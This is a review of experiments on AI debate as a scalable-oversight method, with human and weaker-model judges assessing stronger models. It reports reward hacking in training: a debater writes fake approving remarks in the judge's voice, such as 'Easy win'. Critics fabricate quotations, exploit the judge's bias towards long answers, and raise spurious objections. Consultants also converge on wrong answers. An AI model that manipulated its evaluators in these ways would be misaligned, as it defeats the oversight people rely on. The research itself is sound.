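Researchers at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic dropped nearly all the debate rules and relied on a trained judge, whereas the OpenAI team had added a rule whenever a dishonest debater found a new trick. The judge and both debaters share one conversation, in which the judge can ask the debaters anything and nobody has to break an argument into narrower rounds. In the NYU experiments, the judge also decided when to end the conversation.

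### A debate with few rules

A 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes the design. A question has two possible answers, and two debaters, usually copies of one language model, each argue for a different one. The judge reads the whole transcript and does not have to pick one decisive claim. She has no written rule for how severely to treat a lie or an unanswered question. She practises on questions with known answers and learns which habits lead her to correct verdicts, while the debaters learn what convinces her.

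The judge can also decline to choose. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a judge who thinks one debater did much better but still gives each answer a 50% probability, because neither debater made a complete case. Bowman, who worked on the design with both groups, would accept many undecided debates as long as the decided ones were right. A tentative answer about which molecules might treat a new disease would be of little use.

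The designers expected this to be less brittle than a format in which one narrow claim decides the whole debate. They also hoped it would reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, because a judge who cannot tell whether a long argument hides a flaw does not have to accept or reject it.

The drawback is that some questions take an extreme amount of work to settle and others may be impossible. The judge has to see a full case that she understands, whereas in the 2018 proposal she could rely on claims that nobody challenged and so needed to see only a small part of the argument. Bowman says this rules out, for example, an answer whose proof has to go through an exponential number of cases. Michael and colleagues accept that a judge who demands positive proof gives up some of the power of the original proposal, but they hope that judges can give more weight to an opponent's silence as debaters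 improve.

In this design, the opponent's criticism and the judge's refusal to decide without a complete case both protect her against a false answer. Bowman considers these protections partly redundant but wants both, because he does not trust human reasoning enough to rely on the judge's scrutiny alone.

### Short debates that did not help

NYU researchers had already tried much shorter debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing explanation for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. People who had not read the full text then answered the question using both explanations, but the explanations did not make them more accurate.

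*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Parrish's, suggest several reasons. The judges in the earlier studies had 90 seconds with the text and may have learned as much by skimming it as they could from the arguments. They also could not question the debaters. The debaters knew that the exchange would end after one rebuttal at most, so they never had to defend a claim for long. All are plausible, but the later study changed all three conditions at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

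### Paying for another round

Michael and colleagues ran their study from February to August 2023 with 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from NYU's debating team. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Only the debaters had read the story. In each speech, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.

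The judge began by saying how probable she thought each answer was. The debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second debater spoke in turn until the judge ended the debate, which only she could do.

In a pilot, the team left the judge out of the conversation and let the debaters stop when they both agreed to. These debates often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated how clear their case was to somebody who had not read the story. In others, the debaters repeated the same points because they could not tell whether they had already convinced the judge. The team therefore let the judge decide when to stop.

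The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Suppose she continues twice and ends at 90% for one answer. If that answer is right, she scores about −0.25, and if it is wrong, about −3.42. She could have scored −1 by saying 50% at the start and stopping there. The score decided only her place on a leaderboard, since the team paid judges by the hour.

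The researchers penalized judges for extra rounds because the debaters could otherwise have gone on quoting until the judge had read the whole story. They calculated that a judge who is 90% confident benefits from another round even if her confidence rises by only two percentage points, while a judge at 50%, who has learned nothing so far, would have to expect to reach about 63% to benefit.

The debaters were not penalized for extra rounds, because a debater who expected to lose might then have made worse arguments to end the debate sooner. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, had penalized the debaters. A debater who has found a mistake in the opponent's argument knows whether another round is worth the penalty, but the judge has to guess what the debaters have yet to tell her.

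Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, so a losing debater had an incentive to confuse her. A dishonest debater whose answer stood at 5% would score about −4.3, but could raise this to −1 by confusing the judge until she returned to 50%. The honest debater's score would then drop from about −0.1 to −1. A judge who declines to choose avoids accepting a false answer, but she can still reward the debater who made the question seem undecidable.

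### When judges stopped too soon

The judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultants revealed 5.8%, because judges who could not rely on an opponent to correct the consultant kept asking for more evidence.

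At 84% accuracy, the judges gave about 25 wrong verdicts. A third of these followed the early endings mentioned at the start of the report, most of which came after a single round. In one such debate, the judge had to decide whether Robert, a character who kills a scientist, was conflicted or had given in completely to cold logic. One debater quoted a line about a tear on Robert's cheek, and the other quoted Robert describing himself as a being of logic. The judge put 70% on cold logic and wrote that there was unlikely to be any follow-up. She ended the debate before the first debater could reply, and her verdict was wrong.

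Another judge benefited from asking more questions. She had to decide why a Russian spy in a story sells guns to two Cubans. After the opening statements, she gave a 70% probability to the wrong answer, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. She asked one debater how a stolen ambulance was relevant and asked the other to quote a whole conversation. After the next round, she gave 60% to the right answer, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. She asked again, and a debater quoted a passage in which the spy leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. She raised her probability to 99% and ended the debate. The two extra rounds lowered her score by 0.1 points, but stopping after the first would have lowered it by about 1.7.

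Michael and colleagues propose that judges should have to wait at least one more round after the opening round or after changing sides. This seems sensible and would take little extra time, but the evidence for it is thin because these early endings account for only about eight debates. The researchers also classified only the debates that judges got wrong, so their analysis does not show how often judges who stopped early were right. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, so an extra round would help only if the debater or judge used it well.

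The judges probably stopped too early because reading and answering another round took effort, which the researchers thought their scoring had not taken into account. A smaller penalty for each round might therefore make little difference, and a larger reward for being right might work better.

Judges could also place the burden of proof on a debater, and some ended the debate when the debater failed to meet it. In a debate about who owned an asteroid, one debater claimed that a character was lying and that her grandfather had bought the asteroid. The judge asked for evidence of both claims, received none, and correctly decided for the other side with 99% confidence.

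In another debate, the same approach led to a wrong verdict. The honest debater had lied about the story, and the dishonest debater pointed this out. The judge asked for evidence that a second woman had been present at a shooting. When the honest debater could not provide it, the judge gave 99% to the wrong answer. She had good reason to reject the claim about the second woman, but the right answer did not depend on it.

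### Whether the judge's questions help

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also used QuALITY stories that the judges could not read, but their debaters were language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. The debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another model picked the most persuasive. All debates lasted three rounds. In some, a person read the finished transcript and gave a verdict, while in others the judge could comment or ask a question after each round.

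The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21 for the test, which produced 953 judgments. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Being able to ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who asks questions can direct the debate towards what she is least sure about.

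There are at least two likely explanations. Judges in these debates most often reached a wrong verdict because the honest debater chose weak quotations. A judge who has not read the story cannot ask for a better quotation, because she does not know that one exists. The opponent has read the story and can raise such points without being asked.

The other explanation is that the models answered questions badly. Michael and colleagues also ran 87 debates between copies of GPT-4, and 35% of the text those debaters quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% when people debated. In an AI debate about the spy and the Cubans, the judge repeatedly asked for more evidence, and both debaters kept returning to a single line about disturbances near the United States. She called the debate circular and ended it, giving the right answer a 65% probability. Both models are now well out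 of date, so better debaters might make questions more useful.

Questions matter more in a consultancy, where nobody else will challenge what the consultant says. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. One judge succeeded in a consultancy about a story in which people have their bodies altered to live on other planets. The consultant claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the text on either side of each quotation until she found that hardly anyone wanted the alteration and that convicts accepted it to shorten their sentences. She reached the right answer only after a long interrogation, and Michael and colleagues say such successes were unusual.

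The judges learned from these exchanges how to word a question. A dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence in favour of the other answer can say that the story contains none, but a request for the lines before and after a quotation is harder to refuse. Judges also found it useful to describe a version of events in which the other answer was true and ask the consultant to disprove it.

These results suggest that debate works on hidden texts more because of the opponent than because of the judge's questions. The pilot debates at NYU suggest the opposite, because when judges could not speak, nobody cleared up their basic confusions. But the pilot was an informal trial among the researchers, whereas Khan and colleagues compared the two formats on the same task with far more judgments.

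### How reliable a confident verdict is

The option of declining to choose is useful only if judges know when they are likely to be wrong. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, while judges below 90% confidence tended to be right more often than they expected. Judges were therefore most overconfident in the verdicts that people will act on, where overconfidence does the most harm. Bowman estimated that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, even after months of practice and regular discussions of what had gone wrong.

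Khan and colleagues had better results. Their judges tended to be underconfident in debates. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges had answered 94% of those correctly. These debates differed from the NYU ones in several ways, including the fixed three rounds, so it is unclear whether the judges, the debaters or the length explains the better results.

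### Missing text and missing skill

In all the debates described so far, the judge had no access to the story but could understand any passage from it as well as the debaters could, so a single quotation might settle the question. Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

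A judge who lacks skill may be unable to decide even after seeing all the evidence. If the debate is about a proof in a branch of mathematics that she has never studied, the debaters could show her every line and she still might not know whether it was correct. By contrast, Bowman noted that in a long enough debate about a QuALITY story, the judge would end up reading the whole story and could then ignore the debaters.

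This may also explain why Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem. The OpenAI debates were about physics puzzles, where both sides could build long chains of reasoning and had no text to check them against. A dishonest debater in the NYU study could misread a passage, but the honest debater could usually quote another passage that contradicted the misreading. Judges' success with hidden stories is therefore weak evidence that they could manage a debate about difficult reasoning.

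To get closer to that case, Bowman's group at NYU helped create GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The question writers had PhD-level training, and people with similar training in other sciences did poorly even after half an hour or more with a search engine. Bowman wanted to hold debates about these questions, but in 2023 he thought language models were too weak to be the debaters.

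### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had views, unlike the stories in the QuALITY debates. Of the judges, 34 held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical of them. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them in each round but could not end the debate early or extend it.

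The share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised the share of correct answers by about seven percentage points for both mainstream judges (from 64.2% to 71.1%) and sceptical ones (from 62.0% to 69.0%).

The 15.2% improvement that the paper's summary reports for mainstream judges is the difference between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). About half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. For this group, having an opponent helped judges keep right answers at least as much as it helped them correct wrong ones.

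The judges in this study mainly lacked information, since the debaters could cite scientific sources that the judges did not have. The judges probably also lacked some expertise, because a person may not know how much weight a cited study deserves, but few of the claims required long reasoning. In every debate the judge could ask questions, and all the debates had the same length, so the study cannot show whether questions helped or when a judge should stop. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

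### People and weaker AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues published the most recent comparison in October 2026. Nobody in their study had a hidden text. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were either people without expertise in the subject or AI models that score lower than Opus 4.5 on standard tests. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech, and the judges read it only after it had finished.

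The gap here is closer to one in skill than the gap in the QuALITY debates, but the human judges mostly lacked knowledge rather than skill. For example, a person who has never heard of supersonic airliners could learn from an encyclopedia that they existed. The study does not test whether people can judge a long argument they would struggle to follow.

The human judges' improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% also calls for some caution. Each of the five conditions had about 100 of the 507 judgments, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. The debate group improved significantly on its earlier answers, but its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. It also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

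Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy less well here than in the QuALITY debates. Of the judgments that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61.3% were correct. When judges were at least 75% confident, 74.0% of their judgments were correct, far below the 94% that Khan and colleagues found at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy to 75.0% and left only about a quarter of the judgments.

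Adding more judges helped, but letting them discuss the debate did not. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another condition, groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

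The researchers also had people discuss the finished debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the two statements. The judges' accuracy was 50.5% at the start, 54.3% after reading the debate and 57.1% after the discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant. The discussion is the closest the study comes to letting judges question the debaters, and like the experiment by Khan and colleagues, it gives little evidence that questioning makes a large difference.

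The AI judges' results varied from model to model. The table compares some of them with the human judges.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

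Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. The changes in accuracy fit that conclusion, but five of the six models were right far more often than the people, even after debate. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little and could lead them to abandon correct answers. A fair test of whether models make worse judges than people would need questions that the models cannot answer on their own.

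The researchers tried to create such a test by instructing the models to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject. Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief, was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a mixture of true and false beliefs, improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. Both results are hard to compare with the human one, because a model that keeps a belief after hearing good evidence against it may only be following its instructions, while a person is free to give up a mistaken belief. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs in a similar way, and those judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for their human judges.

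## Weaker models as judges of stronger ones

Training by debate takes more verdicts than people can supply. Kenton and colleagues collected eight verdicts for every exchange, and they couldn't have prepared them in advance because the debaters kept changing as they learned. Experimenters therefore use a language model weaker than the debaters as the judge. Kenton and colleagues think developers might also do this in practice, with each generation of models judging the next.

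Some of the same researchers had tested weak judges two years earlier. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues held debates on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked little or no better than consultancy when the judge could see the whole problem. The 2024 team also introduced open debate, in which one debater chooses which answer to defend and the other has to oppose it.

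In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went on to train a model by having it debate itself about the QuALITY stories, defending the wrong answer half the time. This training made its judge more accurate. The researchers supplied both answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to find better answers on its own.

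### What the judge is told

In the August 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether Alice's original final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Alice won if it was, and Bob won if it wasn't. They also told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to be wary of Bob's criticism, since he would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

Alice could use definitions and facts from an ordinary undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. But if she cited an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution "without providing a complete proof of the cited result, her solution is incorrect". The judge decided what counted as advanced. The researchers warned the judge that Alice might invent a result, and it had no search engine to check whether a cited result existed.

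This rule can conflict with the instruction to judge only the final answer. If Alice gets the right answer by citing a real theorem from a recent paper, the judge should still reject her solution. That verdict would mislead someone who only wanted the answer, but it may help in training, because Alice will win more often if she gives arguments the judge can follow. Her usual instructions do not mention the rule, so she can discover it only by losing. The rule also applies only to her, since the judge has no instruction to dismiss an objection from Bob that depends on an unproved theorem.

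Elasky and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on whoever rejects an answer. In their programming debates, the judge had to trace an example through the program, treat the author's defence as biased, and name an input on which the program fails before calling it wrong. When in doubt, it was to lean towards accepting the program.

In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected it, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item of a list whenever a certain index was −1. The program checks for that case on the line before. Elasky and colleagues suspect that telling the judge to find a failing input encouraged it to make one up.

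### A critic who is free to agree

In the May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, no debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read it and stated whether it agreed. Each then gave two speeches, and neither could change sides. The judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran a consultancy about the same solution, and a short debate in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement.

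The tasks were 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem but was worse at solving it than the debater. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater it judged, solved 62.5%. The table shows how often each judge was right about the proposer's solution.

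| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Short debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

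Accuracy can overstate a judge's skill. Qwen3.5-122B solves about 74% of the programming problems, so a judge who approved everything it wrote would be right about 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore preferred macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge who approved everything would score about 43 out of 100. Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 macro-F1 points for the first three pairs in the table. The differences for the other two pairs were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant.

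In the three successful pairs, the share of verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Reducing wrongful approvals is more useful for training, because a model rewarded for wrong solutions will learn to produce more of them.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. One programming problem required a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. With three points the total is at least 5, because the top branch contains all three points and the other two contain at least one each. The proposer's program would accept a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge reran the problem's examples, found that they worked, and approved the program. When the critic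 pointed out that the minimum was higher than the program assumed, the judge tried the case of three points itself and found the mistake.

The gpt-oss-20B judge made much less use of a good objection. In one case, a critic correctly told it that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program handling 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence. This judge did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. In the successful pairs, the share after debate was at least 91%. Claude Opus did the labelling and no person checked it, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

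The two conditions are still a hypothesis because they rest on only five pairs. The successful judges also scored within three points of their critics' macro-F1, so they were only about as reliable as the critics. Nobody had trained these critics to win, and a critic trained to win might mislead the judge.

How much debate helps depends heavily on how badly the judge does without a critic. For the larger Qwen pair, removing the four demanding instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy from 69.2 to 77.4 but barely changed it after debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the judge was as large as the debaters, the advantage fell to 3.3 points with the original instructions and to 1.9, no longer significant, with the shorter ones. However, gpt-oss-20B scored worse in every format without the four instructions, partly because it more often failed to write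 its verdict in a readable form.

A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that after a debate, judges approved 90% of the solutions the answer key marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and bad tests, and a later review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task required a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last, but its test passed only programs that gave nine entries for 1 to 10 January. Both debaters' programs gave ten and the judge approved them, but the test marked them wrong, so the judge's approval counted as an error.

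### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so their results cannot show what happens when debaters learn to exploit the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose Alice solves 70 problems out of 100, and the judge approves 65 of her correct solutions and 15 of her wrong ones, giving her 80 rewards. If she then learns a style that persuades the judge to approve 69 of the correct solutions and 28 of the wrong ones, she gets 97 rewards but still solves only 70 problems.

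Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. In the example, the judge's score falls from 0.49 to 0.14.

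The debater in their experiment was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon passed it. In the main comparison, Alice either submitted her solution alone or faced one criticism from Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third condition that trained Alice on them directly.

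Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Adding Bob kept the judge reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points from adding Bob is small, and the researchers concede that their statistics overstate its certainty, because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent. They care more that the accuracy lasted, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when a model has passed its peak, and so does not know when to stop training.

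After 30% of the training, about 90% of the solutions Alice wrote without Bob contained remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver has to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that the last letter to arrive would always be the first one typed after lunch, although the secretary might already have typed it. She then added approving comments in the judge's name, along with the words "Easy win", and the judge accepted the solution. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

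Bob stopped this, but he did not become an honest critic. The researchers usually told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned nothing when all the votes went to Alice, and later he rarely conceded. Instead, he pointed out real gaps in her reasoning or quibbled about the problem's wording. He ended up behaving the same way when the researchers told him to make the strongest case he could against every solution.

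Bob also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Word limits worked, but they may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Wells, Velja and colleagues had a similar problem in *Research Update* (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions in that study became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

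In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. This time, letting Alice reply to Bob helped. The judge was most reliable with her rebuttal, less reliable with Bob's criticism alone, and least reliable without Bob. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge. During the debates, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with accusations in capital letters.

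Training also overcame an instruction to cheat. Alice was told to give a convincing wrong answer and at first did so, but soon learned that solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers consider this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is only following an instruction.

The judge may also limit what Bob can learn. Bob became reasonably good at classifying solutions when the researchers rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too inconsistent.

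Judging only the final answer makes debate harder as well. Even if Bob exposes a bad step, Alice may have reached the right answer by luck, so the judge still has to work out whether her answer is wrong. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments for a related reason. In a pilot debate, the proposer's final number was right, but the critic had accepted the most important step without checking it.

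### Debaters who believe what they say

Bob has to attack solutions he may think are correct, and many earlier experiments made one debater defend an answer it might not believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how much this matters. They used moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. Four models answered each question five times, then answered a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models were consistent, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated for three rounds before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

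All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they believed, both in debate and in consultancy. When they could choose a side, though, they often gave up their own view to please a judge whom the researchers had described as likely to disagree with them, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. They rarely switched sides without such a description.

These results suggest that assigning sides can help or hinder the judge, depending on what the debaters believe. If both believe the correct answer, the one assigned the wrong answer will argue less well, and the judge will find the truth more easily than if that debater were sincere. If both believe the wrong answer, as may happen on a hard question, the debater defending the truth is at a disadvantage. Debaters who choose their own sides don't have to argue against their beliefs, but one who knows the judge's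 prejudices may choose the answer that fits them.

Haiku's own opinions could also explain the main result. Carro and colleagues did not measure them, and on average Haiku chose the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts on a question, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' opinions on most questions, sincere debaters would have won more often even if their arguments were no better than their opponents'. A second test is consistent with this explanation: GPT-5 compared single arguments without information about what the debaters believed, and tended to rate the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. The questions also have no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether sincere debaters would make a judge more accurate.

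### Asking the models to settle the dispute

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, give up on making the models compete. They argue that a weak judge cannot reliably choose between two sophisticated arguments, so the models should try to reach agreement first. The idea comes from human mediation. Two models, which the researchers call consultants, answer a question separately. If they disagree, they proceed as follows:

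1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
2. Each reconsiders how likely its answer is to be right, then keeps that answer or adopts the other one.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge reads the transcript and gives an answer.

The researchers tested this on 620 difficult, mostly graduate-level multiple-choice questions that one consultant had answered correctly and the other had not. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were the much weaker GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five rounds.

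On average, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after the consultants tried to settle their dispute, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from two consultants who never interacted, 49.2% after a debate, and 19.6% with no help. The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set. But a judge who always accepted the stronger consultant's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

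That comparison is a little unfair, because a judge might not know which consultant is stronger. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a subset in which each consultant was right about half the time. The new method still beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations. Judges were right 66% to 77% of the time on GPQA, where the discussion clearly helped. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, they were right 34% to 52% of the time, no better than picking a consultant at random.

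The judge in this method is supposed to verify what the consultants agree on, but it almost never rejected their answer. If it always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

P(both consultants end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 eventually agreed on 365 of 367 questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 363 times. It was right on 218 questions altogether. On at least 145 questions, or about 40%, it must therefore have accepted a wrong answer on which both consultants agreed. In every one of those cases, one consultant had started with the right answer and given it up.

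Jiang and colleagues call this outcome an agreement trap and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on AI systems. They also prove that their method beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants' confidence is accurate enough. They measure the error in a consultant's confidence by β, the average squared difference between the probability it states and the outcome. The proof shows that both consultants end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, a bound that exceeds one half only if β is below 0.0625. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75%, so even a consultant who was always highly confident and always right would score exactly 0.0625. Averaged over all their moves, the four consultants scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as a consultant who always says 50%, so the proof does not explain the experimental results.

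The researchers assume that both consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. They consider their method and debate similarly vulnerable to dishonesty. This seems generous to their method, because a debater gains by exposing an opponent's error, whereas two consultants who share a goal might find it easier to agree on a convenient mistake, especially if they are copies of one model. Nobody has yet tested this by training models with the method.

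### Which design choices made a difference

The table lists comparisons that changed one feature of the procedure and kept most of the rest the same.

| Choice | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns, without training | One criticism or two full rounds of speeches (Elasky and colleagues) | No measurable difference |
| Number of turns, in training | With or without Alice's rebuttal (Kenton and colleagues) | The rebuttal helped only a weakened judge |
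| A second adviser | One consultant or two, with no critic (Elasky and colleagues) | No clear change for one judge, 5.6 points lower macro-F1 for another |
| Order of speaking | Speaking at the same time or in turn (Carro and colleagues) | Speaking in turn favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing |
| Form of the verdict | Marking one solution or choosing the better of two, without Bob (Kenton and colleagues) | Alice exploited the judge faster when it compared two |

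The results on the number of turns are fairly consistent. Extra speeches add little if the judge can check the first criticism itself, but a judge too weak to do that may need the other side's reply, particularly when the critic has learned to bluff. Elasky and colleagues' full debates also used about twice as much text as their short ones, so a developer who needs only a verdict has little reason to run them.

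The main difference between two consultants and a debate is that neither consultant examines the other's answer, so the results in the table suggest that the critic's checking matters more than having a second speaker. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic who did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by having the debaters write several speeches and keep the best. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic added little.

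No one has cleanly tested the effect of freedom to agree. Elasky and colleagues always let the critic agree and did not run the same models with a critic that had to object. Jiang and colleagues compared models that could change their minds with models that could not, but they also gave the first group a shared goal, told it to look for a crux, and let it stop early. Any of these differences could explain the result. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, and the results were no better than without Bob, although a draw is not quite the same as agreement.

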